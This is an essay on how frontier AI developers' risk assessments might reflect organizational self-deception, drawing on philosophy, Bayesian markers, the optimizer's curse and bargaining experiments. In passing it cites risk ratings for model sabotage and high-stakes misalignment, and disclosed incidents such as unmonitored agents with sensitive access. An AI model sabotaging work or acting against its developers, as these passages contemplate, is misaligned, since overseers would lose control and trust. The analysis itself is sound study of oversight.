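# Diagnosing organizational self-deception in frontier AI developers' risk assessments

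## What organizational self-deception means, and what AI companies' risk assessments claim

Organizational self-deception is a pattern in which an organization handles evidence in a way that favors a welcome conclusion, and the people who reach that conclusion sincerely believe it. This matters in AI because the companies that build the most capable models (frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) also judge how dangerous those models are. A company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a product, spend heavily on security or fall behind a rival, while one that finds low risk can continue as planned. This incentive can bias a company's judgment even when nobody involved is dishonest.

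### Self-deception in one person

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls virtually every aspect of the subject controversial, but it gives a minimal definition. A person seems to acquire and keep a false belief because of some motive or emotion, despite evidence against it, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth.

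An older account models self-deception on one person deceiving another, with the same person in both roles. Zsámboki (2024), in *Organisational self-deception*, describes two puzzles this creates: how someone can believe a thing and its opposite at once, and how a plan to deceive yourself can work when you know the plan. Mele, in *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, avoids both puzzles by not requiring a plan. On Mele's account, people deceive themselves when they acquire a false belief in a suitably biased way, whether or not they intend to.

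*Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) describes a business owner who sees signs that her company will fail, but maintains that things are picking up and takes out a loan. She has the intelligence and information to recognize the problem, but a motive biases how she seeks, weighs and remembers evidence, and she believes the result. For example, she might check the accounts only after good weeks, explain away each lost customer as a one-off, and remember compliments better than complaints.

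The most useful definition of self-deception for studying companies is one that Zsámboki takes from the philosopher Eric Funkhouser. It requires only a motive and an irrational handling of evidence. Unlike Mele's definition, it does not require the resulting belief to be false, so a company can deceive itself and still turn out to be right. This helps because the way people treat evidence leaves traces at the time, whereas whether a given AI model was dangerous may stay unknown for years, or permanently if nothing happens.

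### From a person to a company

In a company, different people usually do the seeking, weighing and remembering. One team picks the tests, another reads the results, somebody else writes the summary, and an executive who may have seen little besides the summary signs it. Zsámboki gives the example of a communications department that puts only good results into its press releases. Someone later draws on those releases for the yearly performance report, and the organization ends up with too rosy a view of itself, even though the press office was arguably just doing its job.

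The working definition therefore depends on how the organization gathers, filters and weighs evidence, and on the sincerity of the people who draft and approve the conclusion. It does not depend on whether a company, as distinct from its staff, can believe anything. Much of the distortion in how evidence is handled may come from motivated reasoning, the tendency to hold unwelcome conclusions to a stricter standard of proof than welcome ones, usually without noticing.

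A reassuring statement in a risk assessment can have causes other than self-deception. One is lying, in which the speaker believes the opposite of what they say. If a developer's leaders privately concluded that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and then published that it could not, they would be lying. Another, milder cause is selective disclosure, in which a company tells the public less than it believes, or something more reassuring than it believes.

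Ignorance is a lack of evidence. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automated filters that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on these contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which falls inside that period, lists real-time classifiers among the protections on its strongest model. The company apparently did not know about the gap. But ignorance does not always rule out self-deception. Zsámboki's account also covers evidence that people could easily have obtained if their motives had not got in the way, so it matters why nobody checked.

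One example of honest error comes from 2024. Anthropic (2026) found and reported, in its log of changes to its safety policy, that some of its tests that year lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step before answering. Such omissions can make a model look weaker than it is. One error of this kind proves little, but a long run of errors that all made models look safer would be a reason to look for a motive.

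Honest disagreement is a difference in judgment that comes from different evidence, priors or values, where each side judges evidence for and against its view by the same standard. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, finished examining Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research, with access to a private version of the company's August risk report and a good deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Careful people can disagree like this over the same material, so the disagreement alone doesn't show whether both sides treated the evidence evenly.

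### How a developer judges its own models

A safety framework is a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. METR introduced the concept in 2023, so it has some stake in the practice it now reviews. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published one by December 2025.

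Most frameworks have capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, reporting or review. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help toward creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and applies them to misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

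To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, staff run evaluations, which range from exams with known answers to trials that measure how much the model helps a novice. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document published with each new model. Anthropic also writes broader risk reports, which cover all of its models, including relevant ones that only its own staff use. In these reports, it assesses security and safeguards as well as abilities, and judges the overall level of risk. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

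Anthropic's internal experts carry out the assessment and draft the report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) then approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, receive the report afterwards. Their approval is required only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

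Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can review the decision. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, an internal governance body decides whether the safety argument for a model at a critical level is adequate. At all three companies, the people who make the first decision work for the developer.

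*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying every best practice of its peers. Most companies left it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The scores measure the documents rather than the companies' conduct, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

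Anthropic's policy requires external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the company has redacted so much that a public reader could not judge the conclusion. The trust can also demand a review. How much a review should reassure readers depends partly on its terms, which vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it removed nothing. For METR's November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had far wider access and the right to disclose that redactions had happened.

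### What the law requires

Until recently all of this was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear when a developer has violated its own framework.

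SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception does not cover deliberate lies. Self-deception is harder to classify because a self-deceived company does speak in good faith, so whether the exception applies depends on whether its belief was reasonable.

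The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. A provider can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may see more than the public does. The code also calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

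The legal documents and the risk reports only partly overlap. Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its scaling policy, and says its risk reports address some regulatory requirements but not all.

### Where judgment enters

Deciding which dangers to test for requires judgment. Anthropic's policy treats automated research in energy, robotics, weapons and AI as potentially dangerous but limits its evaluations to AI research for now, partly because that field is easier to assess. Its risk reports do not list cyberattacks among the core threats, an omission that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An evaluation is saturated when models score so high on it that it can no longer show that they lack an ability. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its research tests were becoming saturated, and choosing replacements also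 requires judgment.

Some results could support either answer. Anthropic considers its automated-research threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably involve automation. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

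That gain would be hard to measure. The company must also compare it with the pace it would have expected without much help from AI, which nobody can observe, and decide whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the difference. More staff or chips might explain it instead. A doubling counts even if Anthropic only expects it. Two honest teams could easily disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

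In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*).

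The August argument has a mathematical skeleton, which Mowshowitz lays out. It sorts misalignment into what the company knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow ones. For each it takes

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

and adds up the results. Mowshowitz accepts this as bookkeeping but doubts that anyone can measure the inputs. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the headline claims come in words such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Is "somewhat unlikely" one in three, or one in ten? If two readers differ threefold on each of the three factors, always in the same direction, their answers differ 27-fold.

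According to Mowshowitz, the claims taken together pointed to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic used its discretion to choose the more cautious "low" because its uncertainty had grown. There is little outside the company to check such a rating against, since every developer Stelling and colleagues assessed was weak at defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Assessing a new technology always takes this kind of judgment, and a "low" rating could come from careful work, a mistake, a lie or self-deception. What evidence would show an outsider, a board member or an employee that the choices behind the rating were biased toward the answer the company wanted?

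## Choosing between self-deception, honest disagreement and other explanations

When a developer rates a risk as low and outsiders doubt it, there are at least five possible explanations. The developer may be deceiving itself, honestly disagreeing with the outsiders, making an honest error, or disclosing information selectively (lying is the extreme case and leaves similar traces). The rating may also be right, because the outsiders are mistaken or lack information. An honest error, such as a bug in a test, could just as easily have made the model look more dangerous.

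More than one of these explanations can apply to the same document. In November, METR thought Anthropic was right about catastrophic risk and possibly wrong about its threshold, so it helps to diagnose each claim in a risk report separately. It also helps to separate the kinds of fault. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it commented separately on the information, the rigor of the reasoning and its disagreements. It thought Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence clearly but had reasoned weakly in several places. Missing information may indicate selective disclosure, whereas weak reasoning suggests error or self-deception.

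### Why the conclusion is not enough

Two people can reach the same conclusion, one by fair reasoning and the other by motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem. Imagine two people who dismiss a scientific report on climate change. One wants to remain a skeptic. The other has never trusted scientists and would have dismissed a report with the opposite finding too. An observer cannot tell from their shared belief which of them had the motive. Druckman and McGrath think that a charge of motivated reasoning needs evidence both that the person wanted a particular conclusion and that they handled information so as to reach it.

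For AI companies, the first part is fairly easy, since a finding of low risk usually suits them. The second requires looking at the steps in between, as *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) also recommends. That means finding out which tests staff ran, which results they double-checked, and what changed between drafts.

Experimenters have found ways to isolate those steps. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Thaler asked participants to answer a factual question with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the truth was higher, or that it was lower, and judged whether the message was true. Since they considered both directions equally likely, an unbiased reasoner would trust either message equally. Participants tended to trust a message more when it moved them toward what they wanted to believe.

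A company could borrow this design by having staff write down, before each evaluation, the score they consider equally likely to be too high or too low, and then rate afterwards how much they trust the test. If they regularly trusted the test less when a model proved more dangerous than they had predicted than when it proved safer, they would be holding bad news to a stricter standard.

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) use a different principle, that the order in which a fair reasoner learns two facts should not affect the final belief. In their first experiment, people learned which party's politicians supported ballot propositions either before or after seeing other information. The order made no difference. In the second, the researchers told people to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their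 side only after reading the information, those arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned their side first, the gap was nearly 12%.

If this carries over to companies, the employees most likely to deceive themselves are those who know, before they see the results, that they will have to argue that the risk is low. An outsider can ask who drafted the conclusion and when they learned what it was supposed to be.

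### Likelihood ratios and markers

A marker is an observable fact that is more likely under one explanation of a judgment than under its rivals. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it favors one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the marker under explanation A ÷ probability of the marker under explanation B

Multiplying the odds of A against B by the ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose a board member thinks self-deception is a quarter as likely as honest disagreement, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that staff reran every alarming test but none of the reassuring ones, and judges this three times as likely under self-deception as under honest disagreement. Her odds become 3 to 4. If those were the only two explanations, her probability of self-deception would rise from 20% to 43%.

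A marker with a likelihood ratio of one should not change the reader's view, however bad it looks. For the same reason, a company's motive for making a claim does not refute the claim. If a company would have published a rating of "low" whatever its tests showed, the rating has a likelihood ratio of one and carries no information about the model. Readers are left with what they would have believed without it, which may well be that the risk is low. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low", but the risk could still have been very low.

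People can also reach true beliefs through bad reasoning. Druckman and McGrath mention that people believe in climate change more on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. This moves them toward the scientific view, but scientists would not accept one day's weather as evidence for it.

The ratings in the table are rough judgments about what each explanation predicts, since nobody has measured these frequencies.

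| Marker | Judgment is right | Honest disagreement | Honest error | Selective disclosure | Self-deception | Commonest false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors run one way | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely beyond a few cases | Likely in public versions only | Likely | The company picked the best-looking of several options |
| Bad news gets stricter scrutiny | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely inside the company | Likely | The alarming test really was less reliable |
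| Conclusion survives the loss of its evidence | Possible, if other evidence remains | Possible, with a strong prior | Unlikely once staff notice | Possible, if the real grounds are secret | Likely | Other evidence supported it all along |
| No stated condition for changing one's mind | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, if the condition is private | Likely | Nobody asked for one |
| Private and public views differ | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, through careless editing | Almost certain | Unlikely | The company withheld details that would help rivals or attackers |
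| Dissenters leave | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely | Likely | Ordinary turnover |
| Critics' best argument misstated | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible, even if staff know the better version | Likely | Most critics made the weaker argument |
| Threshold revisions mostly lenient | Possible | Possible | Likely, if the first thresholds were too strict | Possible | Likely | The first thresholds were too strict |

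A gap between private and public views counts against self-deception, because self-deceived people believe what they publish. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes such a gap from August 2026, when Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research but, in a private version of the report, called a doubling plausible.

Redactions alone are weaker evidence of self-deception. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A company with nothing embarrassing to hide might do the same. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it, as we would expect in an honest disagreement.

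Departures alone are weak evidence of self-deception, since people also leave over honest disagreements. When a company misstates its critics' best argument, checking what the critics wrote can help explain why. *Motivation gaps*, an essay by a skeptic of AI existential risk, concedes that much criticism of effective altruism (a movement that funds a good deal of AI safety work) is hostile or lazy. A company that has mostly encountered bad arguments may be responding to those in good faith.

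A conclusion that stays the same after its supporting evidence is lost is a more useful marker, provided the outsider looks at confidence as well as the rating. A developer might rate biological risk as low because its model fails an expert exam. When a later model passes the exam, the developer cites a trial with novices, and when that trial gives an ambiguous result, it cites the opinion of its own biologists. The rating might be right each time, but a fair reasoner who loses a piece of supporting evidence should become at least a little less confident, even when enough remains to support the conclusion. A developer that sounds equally sure throughout was probably not convinced by the evidence it cited.

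Asking in advance what result would count against a safety claim makes this easier to catch. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants researchers to treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. A claim cannot be severely tested if the people making it won't name such a result. Many honest people have never written one down, though, so refusing to name one when asked is much stronger evidence than leaving it out of a report.

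Markers also overlap. If a researcher resigns and publishes a memo that contradicts the company's risk report, "dissenters leave" and "private and public views differ" both apply, but they come from one event. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence.

Signs of self-deception in one team may not mean that the company's official judgment is self-deceived. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, imagine a corporation with many irrational employees and a chief executive who wants the truth. The executive treats the employees' reports as data, tries to correct for their biases, and can still issue rational statements. So an outsider who finds a slanted analysis should find out how the person who approved the final report used it.

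### Seven lenient revisions out of eight

Suppose a company has revised its capability thresholds eight times, and seven of the revisions made them more lenient. (Real revisions are harder to count, since one rewrite can loosen some rules and tighten others.) If each revision is equally likely to go either way, the probability of exactly seven lenient ones is

8 × 0.5⁷ × 0.5 ≈ 0.031

The 8 is there because any of the eight could be the strict one. Now suppose that in a self-deceived company each revision has an 85% chance of being lenient:

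8 × 0.85⁷ × 0.15 ≈ 0.385

The likelihood ratio is 0.385 ÷ 0.031, or about 12. The board member who started with odds of 1 to 4 would now have odds of about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

This evidence looks strong because of the assumption that an honest company's revisions would split evenly between stricter and more lenient. Developers wrote their first thresholds with little experience of dangerous models. If that led them to set the thresholds too strictly, an honest company would mostly loosen them as it learned more. If each honest revision has an 80% chance of being lenient, the probability of seven lenient revisions out of eight becomes 0.336. The ratio then drops to about 1.1, and the board member's probability rises only from 20% to 22%.

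The 85% is an assumption too. If self-deception makes a lenient revision only 60% likely, the ratio against an even split is about 3. The eight revisions may also reflect fewer than eight decisions. If one executive loosened seven thresholds in one afternoon, it is safer to count them as a single lenient decision, which gives a ratio of only 1.7 (0.85 ÷ 0.5).

An outsider has to look at the timing of the revisions rather than their number. If a developer revises a risk threshold because it has learned more, the revision should follow new evidence about the danger, and it has no particular reason to come just before a model would have crossed the old threshold.

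### How unbiased estimates produce one-sided errors

An unbiased process can produce errors that all favor the company, even though that pattern looks like the clearest sign of bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the best estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased. This is because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose estimates happened to be too high, as well as options that are good.

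Their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimate of each option's value has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty options, the expected disappointment is about 2.04.

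Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model, tests each for dangerous behavior and releases the one that looks safest. That version will probably look safer than it is. The two rejected versions will look worse than they are, by about 0.43 each on average in Smith and Winkler's example, but the developer has little reason to test them again.

Transport economists have had this argument over roads and railways. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that planners systematically underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. They reasoned that honest mistakes would scatter more evenly around zero, and they used words such as "deception" and "lie". Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, replied that selection alone could produce the pattern. They took 461 proposed Swedish transport projects, treated the official figures as the truth, added random errors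 and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Plausible amounts of uncertainty created a large bias among the selected projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate deception also happens, but argue that one-sided errors cannot establish it.

If selection caused the optimism in a risk assessment, the bias should grow when the company chooses from more candidates, and a fresh test of the chosen model should remove it on average. If staff are deceiving themselves, the fresh test may also be biased, and so may estimates that involved no choice between options. Picking the model that scores best on a fixed set of tests is innocent, but keeping only the tests on which a model scores well is biased handling of evidence.

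Even an innocent error needs correcting. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. In a simple version,

adjusted estimate = prior average + s × (raw estimate − prior average)

where s is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement errors. If the options truly differ about as much as the errors do, s is one half and an apparent advantage shrinks by half. In the example with three worthless options, the true values don't vary at all, so s is zero and the adjusted estimate is zero, which is correct. A company that knows about this problem and never makes any such adjustment gives outsiders a better reason for suspicion than the original errors did.

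### Critics have motives too

People accused of motivated reasoning can easily make the same charge against their accusers. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* suggests that the prominent researchers who fear AI do so because of a general foreboding about the future combined with motivated reasoning. Safety organizations often depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and someone who has warned of catastrophe for years might dislike learning that they were wrong.

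Both the company and its critics have motives to believe what they do, so a motive alone does not show that either is deceiving itself. The markers are more useful because they can be applied to anyone, after adjusting for which conclusions that party would welcome. A critic who accepts every alarming result at once but demands replication of every reassuring one fails the same test as a company that does the reverse. The company's bias usually does more damage, because the company makes the decision and controls most of the evidence, but this does not make the company more likely to be biased.

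Cowen and Hanson go further and doubt that most disagreements are honest on either side. They start from a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. If John and Mary both see a car speed away, and John thinks it was an old Ford while Mary thinks it was a newer Chevrolet, each should treat the other's opinion as evidence, because it reflects something the other saw. If they would believe the same things given the same information, and each knows what the other thinks, they cannot rationally go on disagreeing. Yet people do so all the time. Cowen and Hanson explain this by arguing that people assume they reason better than others and deceive themselves about this habit, which they would condemn in anyone else.

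If they are right, a purely honest disagreement between a developer and its reviewers would be rare. But their standard is demanding, because Aumann's theorem assumes shared priors, and people can treat evidence evenly and still start from different ones. A rating such as "low" also partly reflects how much danger someone is willing to accept. The theory still provides a useful check, since in a rational exchange neither side should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below its own latest one. If a reviewer can always predict that the company's next risk estimate will be lower than the reviewer's own, at least one of them is not learning from the other, though this doesn't reveal which one.

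### The company that publishes most

Outsiders can only find markers of self-deception in what they can see, and the developer largely controls what they see. A company that makes ten serious mistakes and publishes eight will look worse than one that makes twenty and publishes two.

Mowshowitz lists failures that Anthropic itself disclosed in its August report, including training directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and letting unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources run without restrictions. A rival could have had the same problems and written nothing about them. Judging developers by the number of failures they admit gives them a reason to admit fewer.

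Comparing the share of each company's known errors that favored the company is fairer, though that share still depends on which errors the company chose to reveal. If a company has published no failures, the reader can estimate a separate likelihood ratio for that silence. For example, if a careful company would publish no failures 60% of the time and a careless one 80% of the time, finding none favors carelessness by a ratio of only 1.3. This reveals very little about the company, and its clean record should not reassure the reader.

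A voluntary, unflattering disclosure is some evidence against both selective disclosure and self-deception, but general admissions of uncertainty are weaker evidence because they are easy to make. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment in a pilot study, coding them all himself. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure to make safety claims easier to check without exposing trade secrets or dangerous details.

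## How sincere people in an organization come to believe what suits it

The many people who work on a risk report can correct one another's wishful thinking, but in some groups each person's denial instead gives colleagues a reason to join in. A model by the economist Roland Bénabou shows what determines which happens.

### A model of shared denial

Bénabou, in *Groupthink*, imagines a group working on a joint project. Everyone receives the same news about it, good or bad. If the news is bad, each person either faces it or denies it, by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. Each then decides whether to put effort into the project, and the results arrive later. A person's payoff is

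U = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Effort is either 0 or 1. The project's value, θ, is higher after good news than after bad news and can be negative. The weight α is the share of the payoff that depends on the person's own effort, so when α is low, the payoff depends mostly on their colleagues' effort.

While people wait for the results, they enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure. Leaving aside discounting and any direct cost of denial, a person's total welfare is

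welfare = actual payoff + s × expected payoff − cost of effort

where s measures how much hope and dread matter to them. Denial makes the expected payoff look better, but it also leads people to work on a project they should have dropped.

Suppose that θ is 10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, and that the news is good with 80% probability. Effort lowers a person's payoff by 1, α is 0.2 and s is 0.25. If the news is bad and everyone faces it, nobody works and everyone gets 0. An employee who denies the bad news while her colleagues face it loses 1 through her effort and 2 on the project (0.2 × 10). Until the outcome is known, she enjoys expecting a payoff of 10, which adds 2.5 (0.25 × 10). Her total is −0.5, so she does better to face the news.

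Now suppose her colleagues deny the news and keep working. If she faces it, she loses 8 from their work and another 2 from dreading that loss, for a total of −10. If she joins them, she loses 1 to effort and 10 on the project. She remembers the news as good, but she knows that people like her tend to remember it that way, so she falls back on the original 80% and expects a payoff of 6. That hope adds 1.5, bringing her total to −9.5.

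| Her choice | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Face the news | 0 | −10 |
| Deny it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

She does best by doing what her colleagues do. Their denial makes the truth more painful, because accepting it now means recognizing the damage they are about to cause. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". With these numbers, shared realism and shared denial are both self-sustaining when s is between about 0.21 and 0.30. Everyone would be far better off with shared realism, but nobody can bring that about alone. If the employee's payoff depended only on her own effort (α = 1), denial would leave her 8.5 worse off, so she would accept the news.

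When the project is still worth pursuing after bad news, an employee gains less from denial if her colleagues are in denial too. If θ is 2 instead of −10 in the bad case, she gains 1.9 by denying the news when her colleagues accept it, but only 1.1 when they also deny it. Half of that drop comes from her doubts about her own memory. The other half comes from her colleagues' hard work, which makes the bad case less bad and so gives her less reason to deny it. Denial also helps the group here. A realist wouldn't work, since most of the benefit goes to others, while a group of optimists all work and each end up with 3.1 instead of 0. Bénabou calls this valuable group morale.

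An AI company could have some projects where unjustified optimism helps and others where it does harm. If a coding assistant looks likely to sell poorly, such optimism may help the team finish it. But if an evaluation suggests that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, each colleague who carries on regardless makes the future worse for everybody, including the employee deciding whether to take the result seriously. A company could therefore learn from its ordinary products that optimism works, then apply the same habit to projects where it is dangerous.

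Bénabou also extends the model to hierarchies. If managers' mistakes hurt workers much more than workers' mistakes hurt managers, workers tend to adopt their managers' realism or denial. But workers don't always share their managers' confidence. In an earlier draft, Bénabou (2008) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management's figure was nearer 1 in 100,000. An outsider who wants to know whether an AI company is deceiving itself should therefore ask for estimates from several levels of the company.

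The model assumes that people can discount bad news because it is unpleasant. In two sets of experiments that Bénabou reviews, participants received several rounds of evidence about how their IQ ranked against others'. They responded too little to bad news and more accurately to good news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank didn't reflect on the person. But Bénabou knew of no formal study that had tested motivated thinking in whole firms. His evidence about firms comes from case studies and official inquiries, mostly into disasters, and these leave out organizations where similar optimism did no harm.

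### Taking a side

People can also develop a bias simply by being given a side to argue. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired up business students as the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of case material and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for coming close. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. (The dollars converted into points toward their grades.)

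In the 26 ordinary pairs, plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The judge had awarded $30,560. In another 23 pairs, the researchers first asked the students to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in those pairs was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had not reduced it. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

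*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which some participants learned their side before reading the case and others only after reading it and making their predictions. The researchers suspected that people find it easier to slant information as they read it than to change a fair estimate later. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their sides first again settled less often, and how they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the difference. However, the effect was substantially smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data mostly favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, though the size of the bias is less certain than its direction.

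More information can make people more biased. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that negotiators given more background on a dispute had more biased ideas of a fair outcome. The background may have given each side more favorable facts to choose from. A long risk report with dozens of evaluations could give its drafters the same opportunity.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that also found self-serving judgments of fairness among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. Autor points out that these negotiators may have answered strategically instead of honestly, and the study was not an experiment.

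Strategic answers are a problem for the lawsuit studies too, though paying participants for accuracy helps. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) addressed the problem more directly in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They assigned participants to advise either the buyer or the seller of a company, then asked for a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Advisers earned extra if their valuation was close to that of an expert panel, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers still gave an average of $17.6 million, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.13 million.

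These people apparently believed their biased valuations, as self-deception requires, but they may not have had a motive. Spamann (2024) prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias", because earlier research found that the bias lasts after people have left the role. Arguing for one side may just make its arguments come to mind more easily. If so, someone a developer assigns to write the case for safety could slant it without having a motive to. That would not count as self-deception on the definition used here, although the report might look much the same. Reducing the drafter's financial stake would not fix the slant, but having the same person write the case against safety might.

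### Ethical fading

People can also do wrong without noticing that a decision has an ethical side. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that people often act in their own interest while believing they have upheld their principles, because the ethical aspects have faded into the background. They identify four things that make this easier.

Euphemisms are one. "We accepted the residual risk" is easier to write than "we decided that strangers should bear this danger". Another is a slippery slope of small steps, where each exception looks minor next to the last one. People also make mistakes about what caused a harm, so that a team might blame a user for an attack its model made possible. Finally, people see events from their own point of view, and a safety team may remember the weekends it worked more vividly than the test it skipped. (The AI examples are hypothetical.)

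*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) divides a decision into three phases. Beforehand, people predict that they will live up to their values. When they act, practical concerns take over. Afterwards, they remember having behaved better than they did. This could easily happen with a safety framework. A company writes it before knowing what the rules will make it give up, applies it as a launch date approaches, and later describes its own conduct.

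They also quote a trader who had recommended Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund. The trader and colleagues knew that returns as steady as Madoff's were statistically impossible and wondered how he managed it, but stopped themselves from wondering further. The account fits ethical fading, but it would also fit a trader who suspected fraud and later preferred to sound naive.

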